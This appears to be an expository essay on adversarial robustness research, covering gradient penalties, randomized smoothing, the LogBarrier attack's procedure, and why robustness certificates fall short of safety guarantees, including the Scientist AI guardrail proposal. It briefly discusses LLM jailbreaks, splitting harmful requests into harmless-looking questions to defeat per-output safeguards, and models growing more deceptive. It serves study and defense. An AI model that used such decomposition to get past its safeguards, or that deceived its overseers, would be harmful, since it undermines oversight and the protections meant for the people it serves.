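A network trained with a squared ℓ2 penalty and λ = 1 had a mean adversarial distance of 0.81 in the ℓ2 norm, compared with 0.74 for the better of the two adversarially trained networks. The comparison favors the penalty because the other two networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The regularized network also misclassified 20.31% of clean images.

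The savings in computation matter most on ImageNet, where earlier groups had needed dozens or hundreds of graphics processors for more than a week to do adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman trained their λ = 1 network on four processors in 33.87 hours, compared with 20.30 hours for an undefended one. That is two-thirds more time, although the paper says 50%. They report top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among the model's five highest-ranked labels. At ℓ∞ distance 2/255, regularization reduced this error from 90.21% to 52.79%, but it raised the error on clean images from 6.94% to 10.26%. At 8/255, the regularized network's error was still 95.93%. They did not have the computing resources to train a standard adversarial network for comparison.

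### The dispute over estimated bounds

Finlay and Oberman write in the abstract that "theoretical certification" supports the method. The inequalities are theorems, but they had to estimate both L and ω(ε). They used extreme-value statistics, which predicts rare extremes from observed ones. They recorded the largest value in each of many batches, fitted a curve to those maxima, and took the level that a batch should exceed only 0.1% of the time.

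The table shows that the result is not a certificate, because in three entries the bound on the error is lower than the error that attacks caused. For the λ = 1 network at 8/255, the bound is 55.30% and the attacks reached 58.69%. The other two entries are at 2/255, for the network adversarially trained at that distance and the network with the λ = 0.1 penalty. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that the bound fails on some images and attribute this to the difficulty of estimating ω. The estimates still tracked the attack results better than the Lipschitz bound, which was 100% error at every ℓ∞ distance.

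The extreme-value method comes from CLEVER, the score that Goodfellow criticized in 2018 with his example of rounded inputs. He also pointed out that a computer rounds every number, so any function it evaluates is either constant or changes in jumps. CLEVER gives no warning when rounding hides the gradient, so a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

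In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, CLEVER's designers Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply that people evaluating their own network know it has a rounding layer and can compute gradients as if that layer left its input unchanged. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, measuring robustness against a change to the second most likely label. The average score was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with it, so rounding no longer made the network look safer. This answers Goodfellow's example, but it requires knowing which part of the network hides the gradient. Goodfellow had already allowed that users could correct for known causes, and his objection about silent failures still applies to unknown ones.

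Weng and colleagues also proposed a version of CLEVER that uses curvature, equivalent to the ω-bound with ω(ε) = aε²/2, where a is the greatest curvature near the image. On a small CIFAR network, with the least likely label as the target, its average score was 0.051, slightly below the original method's 0.057. Attacks needed an average change of 0.310. Allowing for curvature helped Finlay and Oberman more. On their λ = 1 network for ℓ2 attacks, the mean estimated distance rose from 0.30 with the Lipschitz bound to 0.50 with the ω-bound. One likely reason is that CLEVER already estimates the steepest gradient near each image, while Finlay and Oberman's Lipschitz bound uses a single value for all images.

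Finlay and Oberman had two other kinds of evidence against gradient masking. First, PGD again compared well with attacks such as Boundary: it found the closest adversarial example for most images, although one of the other attacks did better on a significant share. Second, they used a certification method that does not need the network's own Lipschitz constant.

### Randomized smoothing

This method, randomized smoothing, adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. Averaging over noise turns even a sudden jump in the network's output into a gradual slope. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, give a simple bound for the averaged probabilities. If the noise has standard deviation σ, any change v that reverses the order of the top two labels satisfies

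‖v‖ ≥ σ√(π/2) × (gap between their averaged probabilities)

With σ = 0.25 and a gap of 0.6, the adversarial distance is at least 0.19, however steep the original network is. Estimating the averages still requires samples, but a rare steep spot that could determine the maximum has little effect on an average. Standard statistics can therefore limit the error, and the certificate holds with a probability the user chooses.

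Finlay and Oberman applied a sharper version of this method, by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, to their CIFAR-10 network with λ = 1. At ℓ2 distance 0.5, its certified error (100% minus the certified accuracy) was 63%, compared with 92% for the undefended network, 57% for Cohen's network, and 43% for a network by Hadi Salman and colleagues that added adversarial training. The penalty therefore made the network much easier to certify, but less so than methods designed for certification. These certificates apply to the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, not to the network's answer on the image itself, so they cannot confirm the ω-bound's lower figure of 50% at the same distance.

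Smoothing is slow, because each answer requires many runs of the network. Campbell and colleagues tried to train a network whose single answer would already equal the average. They relied on a 1995 result by Christopher Bishop that training on noisy inputs is approximately the same as adding a squared gradient penalty. Starting from a trained network f, they look for a new network v that minimizes the average of

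‖v(x) − f(x)‖² + (hσ²/2)‖∇v(x)‖²

The minimizer satisfies v − f = (hσ²/2)Δv, where Δv is the sum of the second derivatives of v in all pixel directions. This is one time step of length h of the heat equation, and running that equation for one unit of time is exactly equivalent to Gaussian averaging. The derivation assumes images are spread evenly through the space of possible inputs, which is not true of real photographs.

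On CIFAR-10, five such steps produced higher certified accuracy than the two smoothing methods, but took five times as long as the original training. On ImageNet the researchers had to stop early and got worse results. *Adversarial Boot Camp* (2020) then shortened the procedure to a single pass through the training images, without labels. The resulting network had 86.1% top-5 accuracy on clean ImageNet images, compared with 85.3% for Cohen's and 78.8% for Salman's. It classified an image in 0.011 seconds on a graphics processor, instead of 0.093. Its median adversarial distance under PGD was 2.76, close to Cohen's 2.68 and below Salman's 3.56.

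Only classification takes a single query, although Campbell and colleagues describe the network as certifiably robust with one. The simple bound applies to an exact Gaussian average, which the network only approximates, and the sharper certificate still requires noisy copies of the image. In their CIFAR-10 timings on an ordinary processor, classifying and certifying took 13.6 seconds per image, compared with 13.7 for randomized smoothing.

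### Smooth activation functions

For several years, most researchers considered gradient penalties much weaker than adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that much of the gap came from the activation function. They trained the same 50-layer ImageNet network with ReLU and with GELU, a similar but smooth function. With a gradient penalty, accuracy under attack at ℓ∞ distance 4/255 was 6.82% for ReLU and 30.00% for GELU. With adversarial training, the choice of activation function made little difference (31.60% and 32.64%).

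A gradient penalty is a poor training signal for a ReLU network because the slope of the network's output is constant until some unit switches on or off. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyzes a related case, a penalty on the gradient of a ReLU network's score, and finds that it gives no training signal to the biases, the constants that determine where units switch. Finlay and Oberman's finite differences do change when a unit switches between the two points being compared, which may be why they got useful results with ReLU.

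On a Swin transformer, a modern image network with smooth activations, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reached 51.58% accuracy at 4/255 with a gradient penalty, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training. The gradient penalty gave slightly higher clean accuracy (77.78% against 77.20%) and took 63% as long per batch. They used double backpropagation, which Finlay and Oberman had avoided because of the computation it requires. Training gradients to follow the edges in the picture, without penalizing the size of the gradients, gave 35.02% at 4/255.

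More recent work has continued to reduce the computation needed for robust training. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Tiana C. (2026) computes small adversarial changes from the network's weights without differentiating with respect to the image. On MNIST, the method takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps per epoch, 8.7 times less than training with 40 steps. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) replaces the loss in fast adversarial training with a quadratic upper bound, an idea similar to Finlay and Oberman's derivation. This increased the average distance to the nearest successful attack at all four attack sizes tested, which ranged from 4/255 to 16/255.

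### Current robustness of image classifiers

Researchers now usually compare defenses on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Francesco Croce and colleagues. It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which don't use gradients. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 model has 75.28% accuracy under attack at ℓ∞ distance 8/255, and its best ImageNet model has 62.12% at 4/255. Both models date from 2024, as do the leaderboard's newest entries, and both build on adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman's λ = 1 network had about 41% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against an older set of attacks.

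Robustness still reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The two leading robust models reach 93.6% and 78.8% on unaltered images. Differences in network design account for part of this gap, but robust ImageNet models are still an average of 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or similar design.

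## The LogBarrier attack, and what attacks and proofs show about safety

A robustness score is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it. In 2019 Oberman, Finlay and Pooladian published an attack called LogBarrier, which Finlay and Oberman also used in their tests of gradient penalties. PGD starts at or near the original image and raises the loss, whereas LogBarrier starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it toward the original while keeping it misclassified. LogBarrier therefore reduces the adversarial distance directly, without using the loss as a proxy.

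### How the attack works

The margin here is the highest output among the wrong labels minus the output for the correct label, and the attacker wants the smallest change v that keeps it positive. Finlay and colleagues enforce this condition with a logarithmic barrier, a standard tool in optimization, by minimizing

m(v) − λ log(margin at x + v)

where m(v) measures the size of the change. As the margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the second term becomes a steep wall along the border between labels. The number λ controls how far from the border the wall has an effect.

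The method is easy to follow in one dimension. Suppose the original image is at 0, the network is wrong everywhere beyond 1, and the margin at v is v − 1. With squared distance, the attack minimizes v² − λ log(v − 1). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2v = λ/(v − 1), and the solution beyond the border is

v = (1 + √(1 + 2λ))/2

For λ = 4, the solution is 2, twice as far as necessary. For λ = 0.1 it is 1.048, and for λ = 0.01 it is 1.005. As λ shrinks, the solution approaches the true adversarial distance of 1 and always stays on the misclassified side.

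On real images, the attack has these steps:

1. Add random noise of increasing strength to the original until the network misclassifies it.
2. Reduce the objective by gradient descent with λ fixed, and keep all pixel values between 0 and 1.
3. If a step lands on an image that the network classifies correctly, go halfway back to the previous image, and repeat until the network is wrong again.
4. Multiply λ by 0.75 and return to step 2.

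In the ℓ∞ version, λ starts at 0.1 and falls below 0.0001 after 25 reductions, with up to 1,000 descent steps at each value. The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm involves only the pixel that has changed most, so the team replaced the norm with a smooth average that gives much more weight to larger changes. Unlike the single border point in the example, the border around a real image has a complicated shape. The attack may not end at the closest part of it, so the distance it finds is only an upper bound on the distance to the border.

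### Performance under gradient masking

Gradient masking can stop PGD at its first step, because PGD relies on the network's gradient to choose a direction. LogBarrier also follows the gradient of a distance term that does not involve the network, so the image keeps moving toward the original even where the network's gradients are almost zero. The logarithm helps against simple rescaling, because dividing all the outputs by ten changes the logarithm of the margin only by a constant and leaves its gradient the same.

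Finlay and colleagues tested this by using the softmax temperature to mask a network's gradients. On MNIST, at ℓ∞ distance 0.3, LogBarrier fooled the masked network on 99.8% of images, compared with 32.9% for iterative FGSM, the ℓ∞ form of PGD.

The paper's CIFAR-10 results do not support its claim that the attack also overcomes masking easily. At 8/255, LogBarrier's success rate fell from 98.7% on the ordinary network to 54.4% on the masked one. Masking had removed none of the adversarial examples, so the attack missed nearly half of them. The distance it needed to fool the network on 90% of images rose about twentyfold. Iterative FGSM did worse, with a success rate of 43.9% at 8/255, and never reached 90%.

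### Results on ordinary and defended networks

The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded within a fixed ℓ∞ distance, and the distance each attack needed to succeed on 90% of images.

| Network | Distance | LogBarrier | Iterative FGSM | LogBarrier, distance for 90% | Iterative FGSM, distance for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defense | 0.3 | 94.8% | 62.5% | 0.227 | 0.460 |
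| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 95.4% | 53.8% | 0.285 | 0.651 |
| CIFAR-10, no defense | 8/255 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 0.008 | 0.066 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 48.1% | 54.9% | 0.096 | 0.138 |

On MNIST, adversarial training seemed to add little protection against LogBarrier. On the defended CIFAR-10 network, iterative FGSM fooled the network on more images at 8/255, but LogBarrier fooled it on 90% of images at about 24/255, compared with 35/255 for iterative FGSM, so LogBarrier's advantage was on the images that are hardest to attack. On an undefended ImageNet network, iterative FGSM was stronger. Its success rate at 8/255 was only slightly higher (99.6% against 95.2%), but LogBarrier's average change to the images was more than five times as large.

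These comparisons probably favor LogBarrier, because Finlay and colleagues chose the settings for their own attack but ran the others mostly with the default settings in Foolbox, a public library of attacks.

In a follow-up by the same group, *A principled approach for generating adversarial images under non-smooth dissimilarity metrics*, Pooladian, Finlay and colleagues (2019) introduced a successor called ProxLogBarrier and retested LogBarrier. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at 0.3, LogBarrier succeeded on only 11.89% of images, compared with 23.6% for PGD and 32.9% for ProxLogBarrier. The earlier 95.4% result still shows that the network the group tested then was vulnerable, since each success is an actual adversarial example, but it does not show that adversarial training on MNIST generally fails.

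PGD also did worse on MNIST the second time, so the two MNIST networks may have differed. Such a difference cannot explain the ImageNet results, where PGD's success rate at 8/255 hardly changed between the papers while LogBarrier's fell from 95.2% to 7.7%. The likely cause is LogBarrier's settings, which the second paper left at their defaults. Pooladian and colleagues say the new attack needs less tuning.

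ProxLogBarrier keeps the barrier but handles the distance term with a proximal step, which finds the best compromise between reducing the distance and staying near the current image. This step does not require the distance to have a gradient, so the attack can minimize measures such as the number of changed pixels. It changed a median of 39 pixels to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with 80 for the next best attack. On ImageNet, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, it succeeded on only 33.8% of images, while PGD succeeded on 98.6%.

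### Attacks, estimates and certificates as evidence

Finlay and colleagues also attacked an MNIST network that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had trained with a method that provides certificates. This network's error is provably at most 5.82% at ℓ∞ distance 0.1, and neither LogBarrier nor iterative FGSM raised the measured error above 3%. The true error is therefore between what the attacks found and 5.82%.

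The adversarially trained MNIST network looked just as good at that distance, with 2.9% error under LogBarrier and 3.0% under iterative FGSM. But no proof limits its error, and attack results alone don't distinguish the two networks.

An estimated bound can help to compare networks, but when attacks do better than it allows, as they did with some of Finlay and Oberman's estimates, the estimate was probably based on a poor sample. If an attack did better than a certificate allows, the proof or the software would have to contain a mistake. Finlay and colleagues end their paper by arguing that the weaknesses they found in adversarial training are a reason to develop rigorous guarantees.

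### From robustness to safety

Even a rigorous guarantee of robustness is some distance from a guarantee of safety. An argument that a system is safe because its network is robust needs four premises:

1. The bound on the adversarial distance is valid.
2. The changes that the bound covers include those that will occur in use.
3. Correct labels are the property that matters.
4. The network's robustness carries over to the whole system.

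Researchers can prove valid bounds for image classifiers, but it is hard even to define what a bound for a language model would guarantee. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. A jailbreak succeeds if the output is harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge.

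Failed attacks are also weaker evidence of safety for language models than for image classifiers. Text consists of discrete symbols, which makes gradients less useful, and human experts still find better attacks than automatic methods do. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that automatic attacks typically succeed well under 100% of the time, even when the model has no defense.

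In response, Rando and colleagues propose that researchers who want scientific understanding should study narrow, formally defined problems, as the field did with small changes to images. For example, a problem might let the attacker add only a fixed-length prefix. They argue that if researchers can't solve these problems, there is little hope for harder ones. This is a good reason to do the research, but it does not give a valid bound for the models people use now.

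The range of changes is a problem for image classifiers too. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much protection remains when an attacker measures changes in a different norm. An ℓ2 certificate of size r on an image with d pixel values guarantees protection only up to r/√d in the ℓ∞ norm. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 therefore guarantees only about 0.009, or 2.3/255.

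Such certificates usually don't cover rotations and shifts. A person would hardly notice a picture moved sideways by one pixel, but the move can turn black pixels white along an edge, which is an ℓ∞ change of 1.

A network protected against one kind of change can be more vulnerable to another than an unprotected network. ProxLogBarrier had to change a median of 13 pixels to fool a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 39 for the ordinary network.

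For language models, researchers rarely set a limit on the attacker. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as one minus the greatest risk over all "admissible attacks", so the result depends on which attacks count as admissible.

Supporters of the norm-based approach can reply that resistance to small changes is necessary for safety, even if it is not sufficient. Rando and colleagues accept this for image classifiers. Cullen and colleagues agree that a certificate guarantees the label will stay the same if the attacker is limited to the changes it covers. But a necessary condition is more useful for showing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe.

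A label that stays constant around an image can also be wrong. Cullen and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives every image the same label with 75% probability would receive a certificate on every image. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong label. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a test set, where researchers know the correct labels, but those labels aren't available when the classifier is in use. Attackers may even be able to use certificates to rule out places to look for adversarial examples, so Cullen and colleagues recommend sharing them only with trusted users.

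Language models have no single correct output, but some researchers think this makes safety easier, because the model only needs to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for building explosives, whatever the prompt is. It can still get other questions wrong. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. This is a serious problem for any guarantee about individual outputs, because the harm comes from combining the answers.

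The step from claims about a network to claims about a whole system is perhaps the weakest. In its agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists ways a model that does well on its training loss can still act unsafely. The inputs may change, an adversary may supply a worst-case prompt, the reward may be wrong, human oversight may fail, or the model may develop a hidden optimizer. Robustness to adversarial examples mainly concerns the worst-case prompt.

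A system can also cause harm by failing to act. For example, an agent that deletes old files as instructed might take no forbidden action and still do damage because it did not make a backup. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) found that 14 existing models struggled to list an agent's obligations accurately and completely.

One answer is that no single component has to make the system safe. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues for defense in depth, also called the Swiss cheese approach, in which several imperfect layers compensate for one another's weaknesses. A robust network could be one layer. Cullen and colleagues grant that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect the other layers. Rando and colleagues add that complex, secretive defenses are hard to test. Defense in depth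 makes the argument less demanding, but it still requires an estimate of how often all the layers fail together, which a certificate for one network does not provide.

### Oberman's move to AI safety

Oberman now works on AI safety, but he does not present this work as a continuation of his research on adversarial examples. CIFAR lists adversarial robustness among the areas he has worked on in the past. Vollick's (2023) CIFAR profile, *Adam Oberman, Mila*, describes how he uses mathematics to make AI more reliable, but its examples come from other projects. One uses neural ordinary differential equations, which treat a network's computation as a continuous path. Making the network follow the shortest path can make training ten times faster. Another uses geometry to reduce bias in face recognition. The profile quotes Oberman only on the community of CIFAR chairs, which he says has been "like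 a new career for me".

Oberman gave his own view of safety in the abstract of *AI Safety Theory*, a 2025 talk at HDSI, the data science institute of the University of California, San Diego. He writes that most theoretical results treat a system as either aligned or misaligned, honest or dishonest, while "in practice safety is probabilistic, not absolute". He calls for a quantitative theory of degrees of safety, which he considers necessary for defining harm and making good policy.

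According to the biography that accompanies the abstract, Oberman has researched AI safety since 2024 and collaborates with LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's safety organization. He received an Open Philanthropy grant in 2025 to move into the field, according to LawZero's biography of him.

### The guarantee that Scientist AI seeks

Oberman and twelve coauthors proposed a different kind of guarantee in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Its two parts are a world model, which generates theories about what causes the observed data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

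The system would be Bayesian, meaning that it would weight each theory in proportion to its prior probability times the probability of the data if the theory is true. Its predictions would combine the theories according to these weights. For almost every question, this defines one correct probability relative to the world model, and the proposed training objective reaches its best value only when the network outputs exactly that probability.

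The network's answers are guaranteed to approach the correct probabilities as computation grows. Bengio and colleagues say that current language models, by contrast, become more prone to deception as training computation increases.

A norm-ball certificate is a much narrower claim, covering only small changes to one image, but it applies to a network that already exists. The Scientist AI guarantee covers questions of any kind, including whether an action will cause harm, but it describes a limit that no real system reaches. The convergence theorem for Lipschitz-regularized learning also describes a limit, in which the amount of data grows without bound. That theorem includes a convergence rate, though a slow one, but the 2025 paper contains no equations and gives no estimate of how much computation would be enough for a given accuracy.

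Bengio and colleagues discuss two kinds of error that limited computation can cause. In one, the network finds a good theory but gets its details slightly wrong. They suggest handling this with confidence intervals and a conservative threshold. Suppose a guardrail should block any action with more than a 1% chance of causing harm. If the estimate for an action is 0.6% but the interval extends to 1.5%, the guardrail should block it.

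The network may also miss a good theory. The paper compares the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, with no guarantee of ever finding them all. Giving the system every existing scientific theory would help, but not with theories that nobody has thought of. A confidence interval based on the theories already found could be narrow and still be wrong.

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each action proposed by another AI would cause harm. This addresses harm more directly than a guarantee about image labels does. But a guardrail that only accepts or rejects proposed actions would not detect when the agent failed to propose an action it should have. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* describes this problem.

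Work on quantitative guarantees has continued at LawZero. Bengio's talk *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds* (2026) was part of a seminar series on the subject. In a newer LawZero overview, which Oberman did not co-write, a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator checks them. Training also withholds feedback about the consequences of the system's predictions, so that the system does not learn to influence events.
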